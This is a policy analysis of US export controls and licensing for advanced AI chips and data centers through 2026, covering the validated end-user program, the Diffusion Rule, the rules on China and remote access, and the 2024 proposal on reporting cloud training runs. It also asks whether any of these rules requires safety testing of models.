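The rule that BIS published in the Federal Register (2024) covered data centers in any country where advanced chips needed a license, except the arms-embargoed countries in Group D:5. Either the operator or a company that wanted to supply it could apply. The application had to describe the operator's owners, its ties to governments and militaries, and its current and potential customers. It also had to cover physical security, staff access, cybersecurity, the network, and a plan for keeping Chinese equipment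 out.

The documents BIS required included a technology control plan, which stated how much computing power each use would need. Officials could have learned of a very large training run from this plan, but BIS did not ask what the resulting model might be able to do or how its developer would test it.

Applications went to the End-User Review Committee, which the Commerce Department chairs and which also includes the State, Defense and Energy Departments. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 748*, approval must be unanimous, and the committee has 30 days to decide once every agency has a complete application. An agency that disagrees can take the decision to a higher committee. The operator's own government also had to assure Washington that the technology would be safe and secure.

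BIS would then send an approval letter with conditions tailored to the risks. The conditions BIS gave as examples included letting US officials inspect the site, refusing access to anyone working for a blacklisted company, and limiting how much computing power companies from countries of concern could use. (BIS made a limit of that kind a general rule in November 2026.) Operators had to report twice a year on their chips, their customers, and what the customers used the computing power for. BIS expected the rule to produce only ten applications.

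### Universal and national authorizations

The Diffusion Rule split the program in two in January 2025. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains that one company may own a data center while others guard it, own the chips or control access to them. BIS therefore made the owner of the chips the main applicant and required any other company that operated them to get its own authorization.

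| | Universal | National |
|---|---|---|
| Who could apply | Companies with headquarters in the top tier | Companies from any country outside the bottom tier |
| Where it applied | Every country outside the bottom tier | One country per authorization |
| New country | Notify BIS 180 days before the first shipment | Apply again |
| Customer list | Not required | Required |
| Proof that chips had not moved | Not required in the application | Required in the application |
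| Extra conditions at approval | None allowed | Allowed |

The limits on how many chips each kind of operator could hold applied in addition to these procedures. BIS suggested proving the chips' location by timing a signal between them and a nearby secure server. Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so if a reply arrives within two milliseconds, the chips can be at most about 200 kilometers away.

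BIS also dropped the twice-yearly report on how customers used their computing power. Operators still had to keep usage logs that officials could inspect, but officials would have had to look for large training runs themselves.

### What the conditions protected

The 2025 guidelines, which CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748—Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines* reproduces, contain 19 numbered paragraphs. Sorted by type, they did the following:

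| Type | Main requirements | Prevents diversion | Protects weights | Makes training safer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical security | Guards or intrusion alarms, no windows in server areas, protection against tampering and seizure | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cybersecurity | Federal cloud security standards, yearly outside certification, usage logs, dedicated machines for weights | Partly | Yes | No |
| Supply chain | No dependence on advanced Chinese chips or network equipment, secure shipping and disposal | Yes | Yes | No |
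| Staff vetting | Background checks and a program to detect insider threats | Yes | Yes | No |
| Customer screening | Continuing checks on who uses the chips | Yes | Partly | No |
| Human rights | No support for censorship, unlawful surveillance or abusive genetic collection | No | No | No |
| Limits on serving rivals | No chip transfers to bottom-tier companies, no ties to certain militaries, limits on who can train the largest models and where | Yes | Partly | No |

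Data centers had to meet demanding security standards consistent with FedRAMP High, which the US government uses for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to certify their compliance every year. By comparison, neither California nor New York requires an outside audit.

The staff rules mostly targeted China. Someone who had worked for the Chinese military could not enter the data center without an escort. A former ByteDance engineer could enter unescorted only after extra vetting of any continuing ties to the company.

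The limits on rivals had gaps. An operator needed BIS's permission to train a closed model above 10^26 operations outside the top tier, or to rent chips for such a run to a company based outside that tier. Smaller runs and inference did not require this permission. The guidelines excluded Chinese military and intelligence bodies, but a civilian Chinese company could have remained a large customer unless another export rule or a condition in the operator's approval prevented it.

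The human rights conditions addressed the risk that a government might use American chips to watch or censor its own people. An operator had to show a credible plan to respect human rights or a record of doing so. A state-backed company whose main customer was the government could have found this condition difficult to meet.

### Did anyone have to test the model?

None of the 19 paragraphs required a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities or assess the risks of training it. One required an analysis of the risk of attacks on the data center, covering threats, vulnerabilities, and the probability and consequences of an attack. An operator could have completed this analysis without knowing what its customers were training.

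The guidelines also made operators follow the National Security Agency's advice on deploying AI systems securely, which includes testing whether a model can resist attack. This requirement comes closest to a safety test. The testing could show that an attacker would struggle to manipulate the model, but not whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or might evade its developer's control.

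The limit on training above 10^26 operations did not fill the gap, because it controlled only who could conduct the run and where. A company could satisfy it by moving the same run from Malaysia to Japan. BIS could have required a safety test before permitting the run in Malaysia, but the guidelines did not mention one.

BIS had also limited its ability to add a safety test later. It could impose extra requirements on national applicants, but it promised not to add any when first approving a universal applicant. So it could have required a safety test from an Emirati company but not from Microsoft at the same stage, although the same model would be equally dangerous in either company's data center.

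Protecting weights reduces some catastrophic risk because it keeps them from criminals who might remove the safeguards. But neither the guidelines nor the Diffusion Rule's controls on weights stopped a developer from publishing its model's weights, whether or not the model had been tested.

### An empty list

As of May 17, 2026, more than 19 months after the program opened, BIS's public list of validated end users included no data centers. It listed five companies, four for sites in China and one for India, all approved under the older program. BIS could have sent an operator an approval letter before updating the list, but a long delay seems unlikely, so there were probably no authorized data centers.

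The May 2025 decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule probably removed most of the demand for authorization. Operators in Poland or Brazil had little reason to seek approval for chips that BIS was letting companies ship without a license. The Gulf states still needed licenses, but their governments could negotiate directly with the White House.

The guidelines were still in the regulations in late August 2026. In November, BIS removed most of the Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster. That should have ended the universal and national authorizations and their guidelines, which came from that rule. The 2024 program came from an earlier rule, so the removal alone would not have ended it. If BIS left the 2024 program in place, a Malaysian operator could now apply, because the November rule requires a license for most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia.

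### G42, Microsoft and Humain

The Gulf deals attached conditions to chip access without using the program. In 2024, Microsoft said it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, according to Varma's *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*. G42 broke with its Chinese suppliers, and the two companies also backed the investment with a binding agreement that gave the American and Emirati governments assurances about secure and responsible AI. The companies announced these commitments only in general terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the commitments include testing models for dangerous abilities. G42 agreed to run its services on Microsoft's cloud, which left an American company in control of many of the chips.

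On November 19, 2025, the US government went further and let Gulf companies buy chips for themselves. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. The American Bazaar valued 35,000 chips at about $1 billion and called the decision a reversal, because Washington had opposed direct exports to state-backed Gulf companies.

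If each GB300 counts as one processor, 35,000 of them can train at 16 bits about as fast as 88,000 H100s. (Nvidia also uses the name for a unit with two processors, which would double the H100 equivalent.) Even 88,000 H100s would exceed the Diffusion Rule's standard three-year allocation for a whole country. At 40% utilization, each company's chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 33 days.

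The Commerce Department said both companies had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them. BIS was still "engaging" with the companies about the requirements when it announced the approvals, according to *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025). *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain* (Hawkins) reports that people familiar with the decision would not describe the security conditions. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raises publishing the requirements as part of a clear roadmap for Gulf exports. Publishing them would also show whether they include a safety test. BIS used the Gulf deals as a model for a draft licensing rule in March 2026, so the missing details matter to other countries too.

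The investment pledges are easier to find. In May 2025, the Emirates promised to invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. The day before the November approvals, Saudi Arabia's crown prince raised the kingdom's planned investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. The new figure is close to a year of Saudi economic output, so it is hard to take literally. Neither pledge makes training runs safer, though the Emirati one could help the United States keep its lead in computing power.

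### Can the United States withdraw approval?

A condition works only if the operator fears losing something by breaking it. Once the chips are running, the operator has less to lose.

Under the rules, approval is easier to withdraw than to grant, because the committee needs a unanimous vote to add a company but only a majority to remove one. BIS has also often removed companies from the older program, whose list shrank from 11 companies in October 2024 to five in May 2026. It removed three entities in China in December 2024 (Holland & Knight, 2024), and the memory-chip makers Samsung and SK Hynix later lost their status.

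But withdrawing approval affects future shipments much more than equipment already on site. Samsung and SK Hynix kept their Chinese factories and received annual licenses for further equipment, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. A data center that lost approval could likewise keep using its chips. The government could fine or blacklist the operator, but could not easily retrieve thousands of processors from another country. Operators in the VEU program would have reported every six months, but G42 or Humain could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about a month. An operator willing to give up future shipments could finish a forbidden run before its next report was due.

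The threat of withholding chips is stronger when the operator wants many more. Humain planned to acquire 600,000 Nvidia chips as part of its work with xAI, according to MENA Startup Digest's *G42 and HUMAIN Secure US Approval for Advanced Nvidia AI Chips*. The 35,000 approved in November 2025 are about 6% of that, so the United States could still withhold most of what Humain wants. Delivering chips in stages preserves this leverage, but it would weaken if Humain decided it had enough chips or if China began exporting good alternatives in large numbers.

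Washington's control over the chips also depends on who owns them. If Microsoft owns the chips in Abu Dhabi, Washington can order an American company to shut them down, although the Emirati government could try to seize them. If G42 owns them, Washington has to pressure a foreign company backed by its own government.

An operator's obligations can also end without a breach or revocation, because under the VEU rules the conditions on a chip lapse if it no longer needs a license for that location. If BIS had approved a data center in Poland in 2025, the November 2026 rule would probably have released the operator from those conditions, because the rule ended the license requirement for most countries. The operator could then have dismissed the guards and stopped keeping usage logs, even if the data center still held model weights worth stealing.

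## US chip licensing after the Diffusion Rule

BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule in May 2025 and promised a simpler replacement. The Trump administration drafted one in early 2026 but withdrew it two weeks after posting it for review. It has since relied on two narrower rules, one for chip sales to China and one mainly for chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

| | January 2026 rule for China | Draft withdrawn in March 2026 | November 2026 remote-access rule |
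|---|---|---|---|
| What BIS counts | Each chip's speed and memory bandwidth, and sales to China as a share of US sales | Number of chips | TPP that a data center provides to restricted customers |
| Whose nationality matters | The buyer's and its remote users' | No tiers: the same steps for every country, including allies | The customer's, plus the chip owner's in five countries |
| Is training mentioned? | Yes, in a limit on sharing weights trained on the chips | Not in the reported terms | Yes, as a reason for the rule, but the threshold measures capacity |
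| Status in December 2026 | In force | Never issued | In force, open for comment |

### How the Diffusion Rule ended

BIS published its May 2025 press release in two versions. In one, it "announced" that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule, and in the other it "initiated" the rescission. The second was more accurate, because an agency cannot repeal a regulation by press release. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the announcement at the request of Senator Elizabeth Warren. Its decision, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), found that the rule was still legally in effect a year later. In the meantime, exporters had been relying on a promise that the rule would not be enforced.

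GAO also concluded that the promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule was a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress before it took effect. Commerce had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. Submitting the promise would have given Congress 60 days to use a special procedure to pass a resolution overturning it. But the president can veto such a resolution, so this probably would not have saved the Diffusion Rule.

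In spring 2025, BIS planned to rescind only "portions" of the rule and issue a "more streamlined framework", according to an official agenda entry quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS formally removed the rule on November 19, 2026, 18 months after the press release, as part of the remote-access rule. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS kept a license exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The worldwide scope matters more, because without it BIS would have less authority over chips made in Taiwan and shipped directly to Malaysia.

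### H200-class chips for China

BIS expected its switch to case-by-case review for H200-class chips (those below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth) to bring in about 100 more license applications a year. To qualify for this review, an exporter must certify many facts, mostly about American supply and who will use the chips.

The supply conditions are very strict as written. Under the Federal Register text, sales to China may not delay any American order for any of the exporter's advanced chips. The exporter must also certify that production for China will not divert factory capacity from similar or more advanced chips for American users. Read literally, this would block almost every sale during a chip shortage, since a factory making H200s for China could have made other chips for American users. How much the conditions restrict sales therefore depends heavily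 on how literally BIS reads them.

The volume cap is easier to check, since it limits shipments to China to 50% of a product's US shipments since launch. BIS described the cap in units in its explanation and in TPP in the legal text, but the two are equivalent for a single chip model. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could send 500,000 to China. The cap stops growing once American customers switch to newer chips. It also applies to each product separately, so AMD's sales of the MI325X do not count toward Nvidia's cap.

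BIS wrote that it wanted to keep the destination country's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States. A cap based on American sales suits that aim because it limits China relative to the United States, but it does not limit how much computing power any one Chinese company can acquire. Officials were discussing such a limit in March, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026), and would have counted AMD's equivalent chips toward it. Even under that cap, a company using 75,000 H200s at 40% utilization could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 39 days.

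The US laboratory that tests each shipment must have no financial stake in the deal and no Chinese owner, and BIS can disqualify it at any time for any reason. Chips made in Taiwan must enter the United States first, because the testing takes place there and only exports from the United States get case-by-case review. On entry, they are subject to a 25% tariff. Pillsbury describes the tariff as narrow. It covers two small ranges of TPP and memory bandwidth, one around the H200 and one around the MI325X. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so the government appears to be using this import tariff to collect the 25% fee that President Trump announced in December 2025.

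### Remote users and trained weights

A Chinese cloud company that buys H200s will rent many of them out, so the January rule also covers its customers. The exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users located or headquartered in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. The buyer must describe how it will screen its customers and keep out military, intelligence and blacklisted users. The rule sets no schedule for updating the list, although a large cloud company may gain and lose customers every day.

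The rule also restricts who can receive or use models trained on the chips. If the buyer rents out remote servers and processing, known as infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its customers will transfer weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without BIS's permission. The buyer and its customers also may not give a prohibited party, such as the Chinese military, remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips.

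This condition is stranger than 4E091, the Diffusion Rule's control on weights. It has no size threshold, so it applies to a small translation model as much as to a frontier system, and it has no exemption for published weights. Chinese companies often publish their models, and a company that did so after training on rented H200s would seem to violate the condition by giving the weights to everyone. But a laboratory that bought its own H200s and rented none of them out would not face the condition at all, however dangerous its model.

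BIS would also struggle to detect violations. It can compare the sales figures in an application with customs records, and a laboratory can test a chip. But once the chips are in China, BIS relies mostly on the American exporter to pass on its Chinese customer's promises.

### The draft for every country

Of the three designs, only the withdrawn draft would have replaced the Diffusion Rule's worldwide system. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that companies would have needed US permission for virtually all exports of AI chips. The draft dropped the country tiers, so a buyer in France would have faced the same steps as one in Malaysia.

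Those steps depended on quantity, with thresholds at 1,000 and 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. For 200,000 or more, officials considered requiring the foreign country to invest in American AI data centers or give security guarantees, according to a document that Alper and Nellis described for Reuters. Reuters' *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports* adds that foreign companies wanting up to 100,000 chips would have needed their government to give Washington assurances.

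If each GB300 counts as one processor, the quantities compare with the Diffusion Rule's limits as follows:

| Step in the draft | Approximate equivalent in H100s | Time to 10^26 operations | Nearest limit in the Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 GB300s | 2,500 | 3.2 years | 1,700 H100s a year without a license |
| 100,000 GB300s | 250,000 | 12 days | 270,000 H100s for an approved national operator in late 2026 |
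| 200,000 GB300s | 500,000 | 6 days | None: the highest fixed limit was 320,000 H100s |

The times assume 40% utilization at 16-bit precision. On these estimates, a buyer could have acquired enough chips for a frontier training run well before reaching the top step. The Diffusion Rule started from the size of a frontier cluster, while the draft seems to have started from what Washington should get in return for approving a very large order. The reported terms offered investment in American data centers and security guarantees as alternatives. Security guarantees might stop a foreign operator from renting chips to a Chinese company, but investment would not, so a rich government might have been able to pay for access instead of protecting the chips.

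The Commerce Department said on March 5 that officials were discussing how to formalize the approach of the Gulf deals, and it promised not to return to the "burdensome, overreaching, and disastrous" Diffusion Rule (Freifeld, 2026). People who knew the draft told Reuters that it also looked quite burdensome. It could have been more burdensome than the Diffusion Rule for companies in London or Tokyo, because that rule had let them buy unlimited chips without a license.

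The government sent the draft for review on February 26 under the title "AI Action Plan Implementation" and withdrew it on March 13 without giving a reason. An unnamed official said all the discussions had been preliminary, while a former official told Reuters that the administration was probably divided over how to combine AI dominance with national security. Three days after the withdrawal, the Commerce Department launched a program to promote exports of complete packages of American AI technology, which a paper from Fudan University in Shanghai treats as a distinct but parallel initiative. This supports the former official's account, because one part of the department was seeking foreign customers just after another had tried to make nearly all of them apply for permission.

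### Renting chips outside China

Neither the January rule nor the draft settled how to treat Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. BIS had long held that providing computing power over a network was not an export. Its remote-access rule of November 2026 keeps that position and still controls the movement of chips, but whether a shipment needs a license now depends on who will use the chips remotely.

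The limit of 12 million TPP for companies from Macau and the D:5 countries applies when a supplier knows that the data center will exceed it. In export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so a supplier cannot avoid the rule by not asking. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centers and exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. It reviews license applications case by case.

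The rule also covers customers added after the chips are imported. Suppose a German data center imports 5,000 H100s to serve European companies and a year later agrees to rent 800 of them to a Chinese developer. Those 800 chips have a combined TPP of about 12.7 million, so the data center needs a license for the change of use, even though no chip has moved. It would not need one to rent out 700. BIS's explanation refers to "companies" in some places and "an entity" in others, which could lead to disputes over whether two unrelated Chinese customers with 400 chips each would count together.

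Data centers already providing this much computing power to restricted companies have until February 17, 2027, 90 days after November 19, to get a license. Those that do not will "face future export restrictions". This threatens operators that plan to expand much more than those that already have all the chips they want. Morrison Foerster says BIS also made "significant but contestable assertions" about the legality of earlier arrangements, so some operators may have to worry about past services too.

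BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed or products for an online shop. ByteDance is an obvious beneficiary because TikTok relies on such a system. The exemption is the only part of the remote-access control that depends on what the customer does with the chips, and it will be difficult to police. A customer could run recommendations during the day and train a language model on the same processors at night, and the data center would have to monitor the customer's work closely to notice.

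With both 2026 rules in force, a Chinese company's access to H200s depends on an odd combination of location and ownership:

| What the company wants to do | Treatment under US export rules |
|---|---|
| Buy H200s for a site in China | Case-by-case review, if the exporter meets the January conditions |
| Buy H200s for its own site in Malaysia | Presumption of denial |
| Rent up to 12 million TPP from a foreign data center | No license needed on account of the customer |
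| Rent more than that from a foreign data center | Case-by-case review |
| Rent from a data center in the United States | Outside the November rule, which covers overseas data centers |

The first two rows are hard to justify as strategic denial, because American officials could inspect a site in Malaysia more easily than one in China, and Malaysia would be less likely to use the chips for military purposes. The third row is easier to justify, since chips totaling 12 million TPP would take more than a decade to perform 10^26 operations. The cap of 75,000 H200s that officials discussed for each buyer inside China would have allowed about 99 times as much TPP.

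### Five countries and an exemption for American companies

Under the November rule, exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customers are. BIS considers these countries to have a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add more after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. BIS also restored the older license requirements for the Middle East, Central Asia and some other places. Exporters no longer need licenses for most countries in the Diffusion Rule's middle tier, including India and Poland.

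The world therefore still falls into three groups: countries that can receive chips freely, countries that need a license, and countries that BIS will usually refuse. The main change from the Diffusion Rule is that no country has a fixed allocation. BIS also said it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion, and that penalties could include import restrictions and a lower export-control status.

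Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States do not need the five-country license if the supplier files reports, which Stan (2026) describes as monthly in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. Microsoft can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a French competitor there has to apply for one. The Diffusion Rule would have let both companies qualify for the same worldwide approval. The exemption makes some sense as a way to prevent diversion, since an American parent company is easier to punish, but it also gives American cloud companies a commercial advantage over allied ones. American companies are still subject to the remote-access control, so Microsoft would need a license if its Malaysian data center provided more than 12 million TPP to ByteDance for training language models.

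### Megaspeed and the timing of the rule

The best-known reason for suspicion of Southeast Asia is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US officials suspect of passing Nvidia chips to China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Megaspeed and Nvidia made deals worth $12 billion. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over ties to a former Megaspeed executive the week before the rule appeared.

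The case explains the five-country license better than it explains the remote-access control. If someone smuggles chips from Singapore to China, nobody is renting them remotely, so a limit on cloud customers will not help. A license requirement for Singapore lets officials examine the buyer and its owners before the chips are shipped. The remote-access control covers companies that keep the chips in Singapore and legally rent them to Chinese customers.

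The scandal may have sped up the rule but did not prompt it. Wang (2026) reported on August 31, in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*, that the US was considering limits on remote use, which could mean more compliance work for data centers in Southeast Asia. Shortly before the release, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

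The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to issue it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI.) The authorship surprised people who follow export controls. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." BIS's staff will have to process the licenses and interpret a 132-page text that others drafted. The rule's authorship also fits the former official's account of a divided administration in March.

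On November 17, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Industry has yet to respond formally, because BIS issued the text as an interim final rule, which let it act first and take comments afterward. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they provide to Chinese customers from the rest, though some operators may decide that turning those customers away is cheaper.

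### Do any training tests remain?

BIS removed the clearest training test in November, when it deleted classification 4E091 and its threshold of 10^26 operations. The deletion also left two other tests in the Diffusion Rule with no models to apply to, because they depended on that classification. GAO describes a "red flag", or official warning sign, that would have made companies treat some training of controlled models as a diversion risk and check where the weights could go. The conditions for authorized data centers, which CustomsMobile still listed in August 2026, let an operator fine-tune a 4E091 model with up to 25% of its original training operations.

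None of the remaining training provisions depends on the size of a run. One is the January rule's limit on transferring weights trained on exported chips. Another comes from guidance BIS issued alongside the May 2025 press release. BIS warned that supplying chips to train a model for a company based in China or another D:5 country could require a license if the supplier knew the model would serve weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. That test depends on the model's purpose, so it would not cover accidents or unplanned capabilities.

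BIS justified the November rule as a way to keep restricted companies from getting computing power "that can be used for training or running" advanced models. The 12 million TPP threshold covers both uses. This is reasonable if the goal is denial, because a rival can gain military value from running a model as well as from training one.

The loss of 4E091 had a limited effect on risk reduction, because the control had never required anyone to test a model. But it had given BIS a legal reason to pay attention to very large training runs outside the restricted countries. US export rules now do not appear to require a German company to tell the US government if it trains a model with 10^27 operations on Nvidia chips in Frankfurt. The company would have to notify the European Commission if it put the model on the EU market.

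## Cloud customer identification and the 2024 proposed rule on large training runs

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to tell the government when a foreign customer uses their machines to train a very large model. The government could not learn of such runs through export controls, because renting out a chip over the internet did not count as exporting it. The proposal borrowed from banking, where "know your customer" rules require banks to verify who their clients are and report suspicious activity.

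The proposed rule carried out orders from two presidents. In January 2021, President Trump told the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify their foreign customers, and in October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 added foreign resellers and AI training (Arnold & Porter, 2024). Trump's order targeted foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them, and move to new ones before investigators can get the records. Biden's order also addressed foreigners who might rent chips to train models that help with such attacks. Because both orders dealt with foreign threats, the proposal barely affected American customers.

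According to the law firm Nixon Peabody (2024), the new rules would have been separate from the export regulations. Providers would have had to report large training runs, but nobody would have needed a license for them.

### Checking who the customer is

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), the text of the proposal, covers any infrastructure as a service (IaaS) on which customers run software of their own choosing. Each American provider must write a "customer identification program" with procedures to:

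1. Collect every prospective customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and internet addresses.
2. Find out whether the customer and its beneficial owners are US persons. A beneficial owner is an individual who substantially controls the customer or owns at least 25% of it.
3. Verify the identity of any foreign customer or foreign beneficial owner before opening the account, using documents, other methods or both.
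4. Refuse, restrict, monitor or close accounts when verification fails.
5. Keep the records for two years after the account closes or someone last uses it.

The provider has to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. BIS let each provider choose its methods and did not ask for national identification numbers, which it thought would be too burdensome. A determined hacker might therefore be able to use a false identity. This risk matters less for large training runs, since a customer who wants tens of millions of dollars' worth of chips will usually have to negotiate with a sales team.

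The definition of a US person includes anyone located in the United States and any company organized under American law, so a Beijing laboratory's Delaware subsidiary counts as American. The provider would still have to verify any foreign individual who controlled the subsidiary. Under the headquarters test in the export rules, the same subsidiary would count as Chinese.

Foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies are not "US providers" under the proposal. An Irish subsidiary that rented out its own machines in Dublin would therefore have no duties, though it might count as a reseller if it sold its parent's services.

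### Resellers and yearly certification

Foreign resellers buy computing power from American providers and rent it to others. BIS cannot easily supervise these resellers, so the proposed rule would make the American providers do it. A provider would have to ensure that each reseller has its own customer identification program, and give BIS a copy within ten days of a request. If the provider knew that a reseller had not fixed a problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

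Every year, the provider certifies its own program and those of its resellers. It describes how it verifies customers and how it detects large training runs. It also lists its foreign resellers and reports how many foreign accounts it could not verify and when it will close each one. BIS can assess a provider's compliance and request an audit.

The Commerce Secretary could exempt a provider from the identification and certification rules after finding that its program for detecting and stopping abuse is good enough. An exempt provider would still have to file training reports.

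BIS estimated that the proposed rule would cost the industry between $270,672 and $170.9 million a year. The range is wide because BIS did not know how many companies resell cloud services. The low estimate counts about 25 providers, and the high one adds all 1,812 American telecommunications resellers.

### What triggers a training report

A provider would have to report when it knows that a transaction by or for a foreign person could lead to the training of a large AI model with abilities useful for "malicious cyber-enabled activity". The definition lists uses such as finding software vulnerabilities, tricking people into giving up passwords, and spreading disinformation. But a provider can't tell before training whether a model will have these abilities, so the Secretary was to publish technical conditions for determining which models are covered. BIS said these might include an amount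 of training compute but did not propose a number.

Executive Order 14110 had set a temporary test that required both a training run of more than 10^26 operations and a cluster in one data center with a peak capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A company using 40,000 H100s would have reached 10^26 operations in 73 days without meeting the second condition.

"Knowledge" has the same meaning as in the export rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave four examples of transactions that providers would have to report. In one, an American company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in computing credits, with reason to believe that the developer will use them to train such a model. In another, a training run does not meet the technical conditions at first but changes partway through, and the provider would have to report it once the provider has reason to believe that the model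 will meet them.

| Event | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A provider's own customer plans a covered run | Provider to BIS | 15 days after the transaction, or after learning of it |
| A foreign reseller's customer plans one | Reseller to provider, then provider to BIS | 15 days for the reseller, 30 days after the transaction for the provider |
| BIS asks for more information | Provider to BIS | 15 days after the request |
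| The provider learns of a mistake in a report | Provider to BIS | 15 days after learning of it |

The report identifies the customer and its owners, and gives the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of chip. It also covers how the weights will be protected and any security breach in the past four years that exposed model weights or source code. BIS estimated that a report would take about 20 minutes to prepare, which seems too short for the breach history alone.

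The list does not include the model's purpose, its abilities or any safety tests, so the standard report would show officials who was training a model and how much compute they used, but not whether the model was dangerous. BIS could ask follow-up questions about risks to national security.

A provider that broke the rules could face a civil penalty of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was higher. Willful violations could bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

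### Renting 50,000 chips in Virginia

Suppose the rule had taken effect with a threshold of 10^26 operations and no condition about the cluster. A company in Bangalore wants to train a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on 50,000 H100s that an American provider owns in Virginia. At 40% utilization, the run would take about 118 days and cost roughly $280 million at $2 per chip-hour.

Before opening the account, the provider verifies the company and its founder, who owns 30% of it. It does not have to verify an investor who owns 10% and has no control. The two companies sign a contract on March 1 that includes the specifications, so the provider knows at once that the run is above the threshold, and its report is due by March 16. If the company had gone through a reseller in Singapore, the reseller would have had until March 16 to tell the provider, and the provider until March 31 to tell BIS.

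The company in Bangalore starts training on April 1. It does not have to wait for a reply from BIS, which is not required to send one. If the provider fails to report, it risks a civil penalty of about $560 million, while the company risks very little as long as it has not lied or helped the provider break the rules.

If officials discover that the company has a record of hacking through American servers, the Secretary can impose a "special measure" that prohibits or restricts the company's accounts. The proposal is inconsistent about how soon this would bind providers. The explanation gives 30 days after publication, but under the rule text no provider has to act sooner than 180 days after the determination. With the 180-day delay, even a decision on the first day of training would not bind the provider until late September, two months after the run had finished.

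If the company had built its own cluster in Bangalore, or rented one from an Indian cloud company, nobody would have had to file a report.

### How neutral was it about nationality?

The proposal treats nationality differently at each stage:

| Part of the rule | What triggers it | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Identity verification | Opening or keeping an account of any size | All foreign customers and owners |
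| Training report | The size and kind of model | All foreign customers |
| Special measures | Use of American cloud services for hacking | Countries or foreign persons that the Secretary names |

The training report requirement would apply equally to all foreign customers, so a British company and a Chinese one would trigger the same report at the same threshold. The export rules, by contrast, would let the British company buy the chips outright.

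The proposal treats foreign and American customers differently. If an American startup rented the same 50,000 chips for the same run, the provider would only have to establish that the startup and its owners were American. Executive Order 14110 made American developers report their own runs, and those reports did include safety tests. The government would therefore have learned more about the American model, but only from the developer, with no cloud provider to confirm the numbers. The startup risked a $10,000 penalty and a year in prison for willfully hiding its run, while a provider that hid a foreign customer's run risked penalties of hundreds of millions of dollars.

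Special measures depend most on identity. When deciding whether to act against a country, the Secretary would consider how much hacking comes from it and whether it has a treaty with the United States on sharing legal evidence. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb notes that the proposal did not suggest any particular country. The measures are tied to hacking, so the Secretary could not use them against a Chinese laboratory just because it was training a large model. BIS could review the laboratory's cloud deal under its separate powers over information technology, but the proposal set no standard for when a training run should prompt a review.

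The 2024 proposed rule's focus on foreign customers alone is hard to justify if the aim is to reduce risk. The rule makes more sense as a way to watch rivals, but then it is odd to require the same report about a company in London as about one in Beijing.

### Objections and what became of the rule

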